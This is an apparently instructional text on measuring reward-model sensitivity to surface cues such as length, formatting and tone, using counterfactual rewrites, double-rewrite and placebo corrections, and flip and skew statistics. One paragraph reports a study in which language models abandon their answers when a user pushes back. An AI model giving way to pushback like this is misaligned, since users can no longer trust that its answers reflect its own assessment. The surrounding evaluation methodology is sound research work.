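Entailment models can also rely on shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested two older models, based on BERT and RoBERTa, by editing out surface patterns. When the edits reduced the word overlap between the two texts, the predicted probability of entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, even though the edits were meant to preserve the correct answer. Checking edits with such a model may therefore partly repeat the token-overlap check. It is worth first trying the entailment model on a few reversed sentences and sound paraphrases.

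For programs, the tester can run the same tests before and after the edit. The correct program should still pass, and the incorrect one should still fail in the same way. This catches broken logic that a reader might overlook, but it misses changes in behavior on inputs the tests don't cover. It also misses lost explanations or comments, because they don't affect the output.

In a blind human comparison, a reader sees the prompt and both versions in random order, without knowing which is the original. It is better to ask readers whether either version has a fact, instruction, warning or degree of certainty that the other lacks than to ask whether the two mean the same, which leaves each reader to decide how much change is too much. Readers should also say which version they prefer, since an edit can keep every fact and still make the answer harder to use. This check is the most informative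 but also the slowest, so most testers have time to run it only on a sample.

An edit could pass all the checks so far while barely changing the cue. DynaCF requires only that the edited text differ from the original, so removing one blank line would count as a valid format edit. The score would hardly move, which would make the model look insensitive to formatting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not fully remove a cue. The tester should count the bullets, headings or words before and after each edit, and discard edits that leave the count almost unchanged.

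Edits that change the cue more can preserve the content less. In *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025), human raters scored several systems that rewrite text to change its sentiment. The automatic system that best preserved content scored 4.5 on preservation, compared with 4.1 for the researchers' own system, but it changed the sentiment less. Rewrites by people scored highest on preservation, at 4.7.

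Ravuru and Srivastava check both conditions for every edit. They define each cue with a short program that returns true or false, for example by checking whether a sentence contains any of a list of negation words. GPT-4o makes a minimal edit, the program checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, judges whether the meaning survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on its earlier attempts. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, though an edit can keep the correct label and still lose some of the content.

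The program depends on how well the cue is defined. If negation is defined by a list of words, for example, an edit that changes "did not pay" to "failed to pay" removes the listed word but keeps the negation. Bullets and headings are easy to define with rules, but tone requires a trained classifier or human ratings. An edit that passes every check can still have side effects on the score, which the next section covers.

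### Responses that drop out

Strict checks leave fewer responses to test, and the missing ones are not a random sample. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions and excluded the 31 (about 0.06%) that the model refused, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety training. A test set built around harmful requests could lose a far larger share, and the losses would come from the category the tester wants to study.

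An overlap threshold can also exclude from the test the responses in which the cue is strongest. Suppose a padded answer has 100 distinct words, 50 of which appear only in the padding. Deleting all the padding gives an overlap of 0.50, so the edit fails the general threshold. If only 20 of the words were unique to the padding, the overlap would be 0.80 and the edit would pass.

DynaCF assigns a shortcut sensitivity of zero to a sample with no valid edit, so the sample keeps its full weight in training. This default is reasonable for training because it avoids penalising a sample without evidence, but carrying the zeros over into a measurement would be a mistake. Suppose 800 of a test's 1,000 pairs have a valid edit, and their average absolute margin shift is 0.5. Counting the other 200 as zeros lowers the average to 0.4, although nobody has measured the model's shortcut sensitivity on those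 pairs.

The tester should instead report the average for the 800 pairs and how many pairs dropped out, by subject and by reason. Comparing the original lengths, formatting and margins of the kept and dropped pairs shows how the two groups differ, and hand-editing a few dozen of the dropped pairs gives some idea of what the test missed. The tester can also give upper and lower limits for the rate of preference flips across all 1,000 pairs. If 80 of the 800 pairs flip, the rate among editable pairs is 10%. The rate across all 1,000 is then between 8%, if none of the missing pairs would flip, and 28%, if all of them would.

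## Correcting for what the rewriter changes by accident

A language model told to change one cue usually changes other things as well. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to shorten film reviews and "change *nothing* else", it also deleted stray HTML tags. In other samples it corrected spelling and made casual forum answers slightly more formal. These changes pass the content checks because they remove no facts or instructions. But a reward model may score the tidier text higher, and the tester would then attribute the difference to the cue.

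RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which Reber and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, is a method for removing this error. It rewrites each response twice, so that both texts being compared have been through the rewriter.

### Three estimates of one effect

The simplest estimate uses no rewriting. The tester sorts existing responses by whether they have the cue and subtracts one average score from the other:

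correlational estimate = (average score of responses with the cue) − (average score of responses without it)

The other two estimates compare versions of the same response. Re(y, 1) is the rewriter's version of response y with the cue, and Re(y, 0) is its version without the cue. As before, R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x.

| | Response y had the cue | Response y lacked the cue |
|---|---|---|
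| Single rewrite | R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y) |
| Double rewrite | R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

To estimate the ATT, average the middle column over the responses that had the cue. To estimate the ATU, average the last column over those that didn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues also use double rewrites for the five cues they study.

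In an example from the RATE paper, a review that contains the cue and some typos scores −7.6. When the rewriter removes the cue, it also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When the rewriter then restores the cue, the score stays at −5.6.

- Single rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- Double rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The reward model penalizes the typos, and restoring the cue to the corrected text does not lower the score. Because the single rewrite removes the cue and corrects the typos together, it makes the model appear to penalize the cue strongly.

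The error from a single rewrite changes sign with the direction of the edit. Suppose a reward model ignores bullets but scores any rewritten text 0.5 higher. Removing bullets then raises the score by 0.5, so the estimated ATT is −0.5. Adding bullets also raises the score by 0.5, so the estimated ATU is +0.5. In a dataset with 30 bulleted responses and 70 in prose, the estimated ATE is 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.2, while an even split would give 0. When single rewrites give an ATT and an ATU of similar size and opposite sign, the tester should suspect the rewriter before concluding that the model treats the two groups differently.

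### Why the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts: the cue w; the features z that rewriting does not change, such as topic and language; and the features ξ that rewriting may change, such as spelling and punctuation. They make two assumptions.

1. The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether the rewriter adds the cue or removes it, the new ξ comes from the same distribution, which is the rewriter's usual style.
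2. The side effects add to the score without interacting with the cue. The score is then a sum, A(w, z) + B(ξ), where A is the part due to the cue and the stable features and B is the part due to the features that rewriting disturbs.

Take a response that has the cue, and leave out the prompt, which never changes. Let ξ₀ be the disturbed features of the original, ξ₁ those after one rewrite and ξ₂ those after two. The three scores are:

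- original: A(1, z) + B(ξ₀)
- rewrite without the cue: A(0, z) + B(ξ₁)
- rewrite of the rewrite, with the cue again: A(1, z) + B(ξ₂)

The quantity the tester wants is A(1, z) − A(0, z), the effect of the cue with everything else held still. Subtracting the scores gives:

- single rewrite: A(1, z) − A(0, z) + [B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁)]
- double rewrite: A(1, z) − A(0, z) + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

By the first assumption, ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, so B(ξ₂) and B(ξ₁) have the same average and the last bracket averages to zero. The bracket for the single rewrite compares the original writer's habits with the rewriter's, so it need not average to zero. Collecting more responses makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove any resulting bias.

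The same argument applies to responses that lacked the cue. If the scores are bounded and the responses are independent samples, the double-rewrite estimate also converges on the true average, and quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves its typical error.

The cancellation holds on average but can fail badly for any one response. The second assumption is a little less restrictive than it sounds. Because A depends on both w and z, a model may reward bullets in recipes and penalize them in condolence letters without violating the assumption.

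### Where the assumptions fail

A double rewrite compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice. If the second rewrite makes a change that the first did not, that change stays in the estimate.

Lengthening is a likely source of trouble because a rewriter may add facts when asked for a longer answer but keep the existing ones when asked for a shorter answer. For example, a hypothetical reward model ignores length and gives 0.4 for each correct instruction about storing basil. The rewriter adds a fourth instruction, to change the water every two days, whenever it lengthens an answer, but removes none when it shortens one.

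| Original | Score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, three instructions | 1.2 | Short, three: 1.2 | Long, four: 1.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Short, three instructions | 1.2 | Long, four: 1.6 | Short, four: 1.6 | +0.4 | 0 |

The true effect of length is zero in both rows. For the short original, the double rewrite gives the correct estimate because both compared texts contain the added instruction. For the long original, the instruction first appears in the second rewrite, so the estimated effect of length includes the effect of the instruction.

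A sample from the RATE paper may show something similar. GPT-4o lengthened a forum answer about why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good, then shortened it again, and the reward model ArmoRM scored all three versions.

| Version | Approximate words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 0.1134 |
| Lengthened | 120 | 0.1267 |
| Shortened again | 55 | 0.1377 |

Length has an effect of +0.0134 under the single rewrite and −0.0110 under the double rewrite. The original contained a placeholder for a deleted web link, which stayed in the lengthened version and disappeared only when that version was shortened. The final text is also more concise than the original. We can't tell from one sample how much either change mattered, but the two texts compared in the double rewrite clearly differ in more than length.

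The second rewrite can also fail to restore what the first one took out. One prompt asked for hit songs of the early 2000s, and the original response listed five. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote only "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Told to make that more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction to a list that was no longer there. The scores were 0.1017, 0.0587 and 0.0679, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.0430 with a single rewrite and 0.0092 with a double one. The missing songs were most of what made the response helpful, so here the single rewrite is closer to the truth. (The rewriter did not see the prompt, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for cues like helpfulness.)

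Agreement between the two estimates does not prove that the edit changed only the intended attribute, either. To make the sentiment of another response negative, GPT-4o changed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do, and the second rewrite reversed the change. Single and double rewrites give nearly the same effect, +0.068 and +0.070. Both estimates include the effect of losing the answer's content, because the rewrites removed and restored that content along with the positive sentiment.

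The additivity assumption fails if the model values the cue differently in tidy and untidy text. Suppose a model rewards bullets only when the spelling is correct:

| | Bullets | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Text with typos | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrected text | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A response with typos and bullets scores 0.5. Removing the bullets also corrects the typos, which gives 1.5, and restoring the bullets gives 2.5. Comparing the original with the single rewrite puts the effect of bullets at −1.0, and comparing the single rewrite with the double rewrite puts it at +1.0. The effect on the original response, typos included, is 0. The double rewrite measures the effect of bullets on text that GPT-4o has polished. That may be more useful to a developer whose policy already writes polished text, but it is the wrong measure for a dataset of forum posts.

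More precise instructions can prevent some of these problems. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, includes a shortening prompt that tells the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler, keep every fact, number, name and claim, and add nothing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first has a model quote the passages that show the cue, then tells the rewriter to make its edits around those passages and preserve everything else, including errors. Telling the rewriter to keep errors addresses the typo problem, but a tester still has to check that it did.

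Some cues have no sensible opposite for a given response. When GPT-4o was asked to reverse and then restore the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets in which the cue is consistently well defined. They also had to revise their instructions because GPT-4o sometimes answered a response phrased as a question instead of rewriting it.

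### Tests with a known answer

To check an estimator, a tester needs a cue whose true effect is known. Reber and colleagues used film reviews from IMDB, and their cue was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on any sensible reward model. They then planted typos in the reviews that started with a vowel. Correcting the typos should raise the score, so an estimator that wrongly attributes this increase to the first letter will give a negative number.

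The paper prints randomly drawn samples with their ArmoRM scores, including four reviews that started with a vowel:

| Original begins | Original | One rewrite | Two rewrites | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would have enjoyed" | 0.05196 | 0.06177 | 0.06195 | −0.00981 | +0.00018 |
| "Up until the last" | 0.07892 | 0.10911 | 0.10998 | −0.03019 | +0.00087 |
| "Imagine that you" | 0.06417 | 0.09607 | 0.09502 | −0.03190 | −0.00105 |
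| "In the tilte" | 0.05162 | 0.05196 | 0.05237 | −0.00034 | +0.00041 |
| Average | | | | −0.01806 | +0.00010 |

The single rewrites give a large false effect and the double rewrites almost none. In the first sample review, GPT-4o corrected the opening sentence but left typos in the rest, which did no harm because they were in both rewrites. In two of the four reviews, it failed to change the cue: "Up until" became "Until" and "In the tilte" became "In the title", which still start with vowels. Such failures don't matter for a cue with no effect, but they would pull the estimate towards zero for a cue the model rewards.

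In a second experiment, the reward model was a sentiment classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT that estimates whether a film review is positive. The researchers assumed that making a review longer would barely change its score, because the classifier is very accurate. They built eleven datasets of about 9,150 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews were long. This share rose by five percentage points with each dataset, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

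When length and sentiment are correlated in the data, the correlational estimate can show an effect of length even if the classifier ignores length. As a simplified example, suppose the classifier gives every positive review 0.95 and every negative review 0.05, regardless of length. If 75% of long reviews and 25% of short ones are positive, the long reviews average 0.725 and the short ones 0.275, so the correlational estimate of the effect of length is 0.45. With the same classifier, the estimate would be 0 if half the reviews of each length were positive, and 0.90 if all the long reviews were positive and all the short ones negative. In the actual experiment, the correlational estimate showed a large effect as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

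The researchers repeated this with ArmoRM and HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for qualities such as helpfulness and complexity. They estimated the effect of helpfulness while making helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The correlational estimate rose again, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. An estimator with a constant error would also produce steady estimates, and the single-rewrite estimate was nearly constant too, though somewhat less so.

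### How large is length bias?

Much of the belief that reward models favour long answers comes from correlations. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets: long answers to open questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and synthetic conversations (RLCD). They then used each reward model in reinforcement learning and compared the policy's output before and after training.

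| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Rise in average score after reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise among outputs of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

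For the third row, the researchers grouped outputs by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the score rose within each group. On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement came from the policy producing longer outputs. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs for approaching a target length, and the resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the reward model. However, language models judged those comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favour longer outputs.

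Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three open reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, RATE's estimate of the length effect was much smaller than the correlational estimate, and the researchers suggest that earlier evaluations may have overstated the model's length bias. A model from NCSOFT, designed to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, no longer had a length effect but now penalized complexity. ArmoRM had little length effect and did not penalize complexity.

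Correcting for side effects also drastically changed the estimated effect of length on ArmoRM's scores for answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. The scores of the original answers and the twice-rewritten versions had only slightly different distributions, but the difference in their averages was enough to cause this change. An estimate of length bias based on single rewrites therefore needs as much caution as one based on correlations.

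These results show that a correlation can greatly exaggerate how much a reward model favours length for its own sake. They do not show that Singhal and colleagues were wrong about their models, because Reber and colleagues tested different ones. The 2023 models were each trained from Llama-7B, an early open language model, on a single dataset. The RATE study's models were newer, and NCSOFT had built its model partly to remove length bias. A fair comparison would test the 2023 models on double rewrites of their own data.

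The two studies also measure different things. RATE estimates what happens when GPT-4o makes an existing answer longer, which in the stretching example added about 50 words and little new information. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers may get longer because they include more content. The WebGPT policy's answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230. A reward model whose scores barely change with padding could still push a policy towards long answers by rewarding the content they contain. That would reproduce the first three rows of the table without any length bias in the causal sense. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be a legitimate feature to optimise because it can reflect how informative an answer is.

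Their attempt to remove the bias suggests that at least one reward model did rely on length. They balanced the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The original model seems to have learned little from that dataset apart from length and whatever went with it. On Stack, the balanced model kept an accuracy of 61.9% with a correlation of −0.09, so a reward model can learn to rank answers without favouring the long ones.

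Later work often omits this caution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites Singhal and colleagues for the claim that reward models often score long responses highly "regardless of the actual helpfulness", which a correlation cannot establish. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 for two newer 8-billion-parameter models on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. These are lower than the 2023 figures, but they come from different prompts and a different kind of correlation, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They also don't show how much of the link between length and score would remain after a double rewrite.

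Even a trustworthy causal estimate needs a standard to compare it with. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, and it leaves open whether human preference is independent of length.

### A placebo edit

A placebo edit checks for side effects with less work. The tester measures the effect of rewriting alone by giving the same rewriter an instruction that leaves the cue unchanged, such as "rewrite this answer and keep the bullets, the length and the tone as they are", and recording how much the score changes.

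Suppose a tester has 500 answers with bullets and 500 in prose. A language model rewrites each answer twice, once changing the format and once keeping it as a placebo.

| Average score | Answers with bullets | Answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Format changed | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Placebo | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Effect of bullets, single rewrite | 2.0 − 1.7 = +0.3 | 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4 |
| Effect of bullets, compared with placebo | 2.5 − 1.7 = +0.8 | 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 |

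Based on single rewrites, bullets appear to raise the reward by about the same amount for answers that originally had them and answers that didn't. But rewriting alone adds 0.5 to the reward. After this correction, bullets raise the reward by 0.8 for answers that originally had them and slightly lower it for the others.

Using one placebo for several cues reduces the number of rewrites. Testing five cues on 1,000 responses takes 10,000 rewrites with the double method. With placebos it takes 6,000 (5,000 cue edits and 1,000 placebos), or 5,200 if the tester estimates the average shift from a sample of 200 placebos. Rewriting is usually cheap; Reber and colleagues, for example, paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Checking takes more work, because someone has to confirm that each rewrite preserved the content.

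A placebo has to change the text about as much as the cue edit it is compared with. The low-overlap paraphrases in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* would change too many words to be a good placebo for removing bullets, which leaves most words in place. An instruction that the rewriter can satisfy by returning the text unchanged would also be a poor placebo, because the side effects of rewriting would appear to be zero. The tester can measure how much placebos and cue edits each overlap in wording with their originals, then adjust the placebo instruction until the two overlaps are similar.

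When an edit adds text, the placebo should add a similar amount. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open reward models prefer a sentence containing "rather than" to the same sentence without it, and found that they do. Adding a rejected alternative also makes the sentence longer, so a placebo that adds a neutral clause of the same length can show how much of the preference comes from the extra words.

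Placebos and double rewrites can go wrong on different responses, so it is useful to run both on a sample. The rewriter that adds an instruction whenever it lengthens an answer about basil is an example. For the long original, a faithful placebo and the shortened version both have three instructions, so the placebo comparison correctly gives 0 where the double rewrite gave +0.4. For the short original, the lengthened version has four instructions and the placebo has three, so the placebo comparison gives +0.4 where the double rewrite correctly gave 0. If the two methods disagree by more than the scores normally vary, the tester should read the rewrites to find out what else changed. If the placebo shift is close to zero across different kinds of response, single rewrites are probably good enough.

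## Computing margin shifts and preference flips

Scoring the edits gives the tester a margin shift for each one and shows whether the preference flipped. The same model can look robust or fragile depending on how the tester summarises these results over the whole test. DynaCF's sensitivity score is a good starting point because it combines shifts and flips in one number.

### DynaCF's sensitivity score

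Let y⁺ be the chosen response to prompt x, y⁻ the rejected response, and ỹₖ the k-th edited version of the chosen response. For each pair, Liu and colleagues compute:

- original margin: m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)
- edited margin: m̃ₖ = R(x, ỹₖ) − R(x, y⁻)
- absolute shift: Δₖ = |m − m̃ₖ|
- flip indicator: Fₖ = 1 if m̃ₖ < 0, otherwise 0
- sensitivity score: s = (average of Δₖ) + μ × (average of Fₖ)

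The averages run over the pair's valid edits, and μ sets how much a flip counts.

In an invented example, the chosen response scores 3.0 and the rejected response 1.2, so the original margin is 1.8. The tester makes four edits to the chosen response:

| Edit | New score | Edited margin | Signed shift | Absolute shift | Flip indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 2.7 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
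| Length | 2.9 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Tone | 0.9 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Average | | | −0.975 | 0.975 | 0.25 |

With μ = 1, the sensitivity score is 0.975 + 0.25 = 1.225.

That number does not show the most useful result in the table, which is that this preference depends much more on tone and verbosity than on format or length. The number also depends on which edits pass the validity checks. If the format and length edits failed, the average shift would be 1.75 and the flip rate 0.5, so the score would rise to 2.25 with no change in the model. A single number per pair suits DynaCF, which uses it to weight each pair in training. A tester who wants to know which cues a model relies on should report the results for each cue separately.

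The score also adds two quantities measured in different units. Doubling all of a model's scores would raise the average shift in the example to 1.95 but leave the flip rate at 0.25, so flips would make up 11% of the sensitivity score instead of 20%. The value of μ therefore has to suit the model's score scale, but Liu and colleagues' table of training settings does not list μ.

In any chosen-only test, the rejected response's score cancels out of the shift but still affects the flips. If the rejected response had scored 0.5 instead of 1.2, the four shifts would be the same, but the lowest edited margin would be 0.4, so there would be no flip. The sensitivity score would be 0.975. A dataset with lower-scoring rejected responses will therefore produce fewer flips from the same model and edits.

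### What counts as a flip

DynaCF's indicator depends only on the edited margin. If a pair has a margin of −0.5 before the edit and −0.4 after it, the indicator is 1, even though the model already ranked the pair wrongly and the edit slightly improved the margin. An untrained reward model ranks about half of all pairs wrongly, so about half would count as flipped even if the edits had no effect.

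*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition. The model must score the chosen response above its rival before the edit and below it afterward, and people must still prefer the chosen response after the edit. The last condition excludes edits that make the chosen response worse than its rival.

The following invented test of 100 pairs, with one edit per pair, shows how much the definition matters. A pair is "right" if the model scores the chosen response higher.

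| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **Wrong before** | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

- DynaCF's indicator counts 25 flips, which is simply the number of errors after the edit.
- Counting every change of preference gives 19 flips.
- Counting only changes from right to wrong gives 12 flips, or 15% of the 80 pairs that could change in that direction.

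The number of edits tried per pair can also affect the measured instability. Under the stricter definition, a preference is unstable if any meaning-preserving edit reverses it, so trying more edits can raise the number of unstable pairs but never lower it. If each edit independently had a 10% chance of reversing a preference, 10% of pairs would be unstable with one edit and 34% with four. DynaCF instead averages the indicator over the edits, which would give 10% with either one or four edits if the reward model had ranked every original pair correctly.

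### Flips and accuracy

In the same test, accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The drop is small because changes in opposite directions cancel:

- accuracy drop = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / all pairs = (12 − 7) / 100 = 5 points
- flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / all pairs = (12 + 7) / 100 = 19%

The flip rate is always at least as large as the accuracy drop, so a benchmark like reWordBench that reports only the drop gives a lower bound on the share of preferences that changed.

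Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) often found this in language models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found 145 in which accuracy was exactly the same. In half of those 145, at least 7% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Such exact cancellation is more likely in a small test, and these were not reward models, but changes in opposite directions cancel in a reward model's accuracy in the same way.

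Accuracy can also drop when the model does not favour a cue. Suppose an edit has no consistent effect but moves scores enough to reverse 10% of the preferences at random. Of 80 right pairs, 8 become wrong, and of 20 wrong pairs, 2 become right. Accuracy falls by 6 points, more than in the earlier example, because the model started with more right pairs than wrong ones. A placebo edit would cause the same drop, so the tester should also report the placebo's flips in both directions.

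### Close pairs flip more easily

An edit to the chosen response flips a correctly ranked pair only if it lowers that response's score by more than the original margin. The flip rate therefore depends on how many pairs had small margins before the edit.

Suppose that removing a cue lowers the chosen response's score by 0.5 on average, while a placebo edit leaves the average score unchanged. In both cases, the individual shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

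| Original margin | Flips after removing the cue | Flips after the placebo | Share of pairs in test A | Share of pairs in test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 40% |

Weighting each row by its share of pairs gives a flip rate of 35% in test A and 14% in test B. Both tests use the same model and edit, but test A has more close pairs. The placebo, which leaves the cue unchanged, flips 21% of pairs in test A and 8% in test B, more than half as many as the edit flips in each test.

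In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) observed a similar pattern in language models when a user disputes their answers. They asked each model the same moral question 21 times to see how settled its answer was. They then replayed one of its answers, with or without a line of pushback after it, and compared how often the model switched. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, pushback raised the rate of changed answers by about 40 percentage points more on unsettled questions than on those the model had always answered the same way. For one model, the increase was 92 points on its ten least settled questions and 25.5 points across all 240.

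Settled questions were so numerous that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. Huang and Zhang therefore recommend reporting both the effect and the number of questions at each level of certainty.

The tester can sort the pairs by the absolute size of a reward model's original margin, divide them into four equal groups and report the flip rate for each. Pairs the model originally ranked correctly and incorrectly need separate rates, because an edit that shifts the margin toward the correct response can flip only the incorrectly ranked pairs. The groups should be based on each model's own margins, because a pair that is nearly tied for one model may have a large margin for another.

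Some flips between responses with close scores may not matter much. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) puts each prompt's scores on a common scale and treats two responses as equivalent if they are within 0.10 of each other. A tester could also set a tolerance and count a flip only when the margin goes from clearly positive to clearly negative. The right tolerance depends on how the scores will be used. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, even a tiny lead determines which response the user sees.

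### Signed shifts, absolute shifts and the skew rate

An absolute shift does not show whether the score rose or fell, and its average is zero only if every shift is zero. If an edit produces normally distributed shifts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute shift is √(2/π), or about 0.80. An edit that lowers the score by 0.8 on every pair gives almost the same figure. The average signed shift distinguishes the two edits, since it is close to 0 for the first and −0.8 for the second.

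The average absolute shift also changes little when a perturbation has a moderate, consistent effect. With the same random variation, a true average shift of −0.5 raises it only from 0.80 to 0.90, and a true average shift of −1 raises it to 1.17. An average absolute shift of 0.90 is therefore hard to interpret without the same average for the placebo.

Signed averages have the opposite weakness, because effects in different directions cancel, as they did for the recipes and condolence letters. If the average absolute shift is well above the placebo's but the signed average is near zero, this suggests that the cue helps some responses and hurts others. The tester can then split the results by subject.

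Studies also use different sign conventions. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the value after the edit from the value before it, so a positive number means the model became less confident in the chosen response.

The skew rate uses only the direction of each effect and ignores its size. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 responses with and without bullets:

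| | Effect of bullets on each response | Average effect | Skew rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.05 on 95 responses, −0.05 on 5 | +0.045 | 95% |
| Model B | +3.0 on 40 responses, −0.1 on 60 | +1.14 | 40% |

Model A almost always scores bullets higher than prose, but by so little that the format would decide only very close comparisons. Model B usually scores prose slightly higher, yet a policy trained on it could gain a large reward by using bullets on the right prompts. Judging by the skew rate alone, one would wrongly conclude that Model A is the greater risk.

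A skew rate should also be compared with human preferences, since people may have good reason to favour one version more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare it with the share of pairs in which most annotators prefer the version with more of the cue. They also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

Equal skew rates do not imply that the model and the annotators agree on individual pairs. If each prefers the bulleted version in 60 of 100 pairs, the two sets of 60 may be identical or may share only 20 pairs. The miscalibration rate would be 0% in the first case and 80% in the second.

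### Comparing models with different score scales

A shift of −1.0 may be large for one reward model and small for another. ArmoRM scored the film reviews in the previous section between about 0.05 and 0.11, while Reber and colleagues' sample reviews scored between −7.6 and −5.1 under FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) therefore uses raw margins only within a single model and compares models by their accuracy and the odds of each preference.

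Even models with the same architecture and loss can have different scales. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference data after some of the chosen and rejected labels were swapped at random. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a model based on DeBERTa, while a model based on Gemma-2-2B required about 33%. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. A correlation does not prove reliance on length, but the results show how raw shifts could shrink while a model comes to depend more on a cue.

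Flip rates and skew rates avoid the problem because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores higher. There are three common ways to make the sizes of shifts comparable.

To compare shifts across models, the tester divides each model's average shift by the standard deviation of its original margins. A shift of −1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0 gives −0.5, while a shift of −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives −0.8. The second model's raw shift is smaller, but it is larger relative to the standard deviation of that model's margins.

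The spread of the margins depends on the test pairs, so both models should be tested on the same pairs. The spread also includes the variation that the cue itself adds. Suppose that content alone gives margins a standard deviation of 1, and that exactly one response in each pair has bullets, equally often the better and the worse one. If bullets add b to a score, the spread is √(1 + b²) and the scaled effect is b / √(1 + b²). The scaled effect is 0.71 for a model with b = 1 and 0.95 for a model with b = 3, so a bias three times as large produces a scaled effect only a third larger.

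Some methods scale scores separately for each prompt. *DARC* (2026) subtracts the average score of all candidate responses to the prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. This needs more than two responses to preserve information about the size of the margin. With only two, the standard deviation is always the size of the margin divided by √2, so every margin becomes +1.41 or −1.41.

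**Converting margins to probabilities.** Zang and colleagues convert each margin to a probability with the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, then compare the probabilities. In the worked example, the probability of preferring the chosen response is 86% before the edits and 82%, 85%, 60% and 43% after them, an average drop of about 19 percentage points.

Probabilities are easy to understand, but they compress shifts at large margins. A shift of −1.0 lowers the probability by 24 points if the margin goes from 0.5 to −0.5, but by only 1 point if it goes from 5 to 4. A model with large margins can therefore look robust even if a policy could gain a lot of reward by using the cue.

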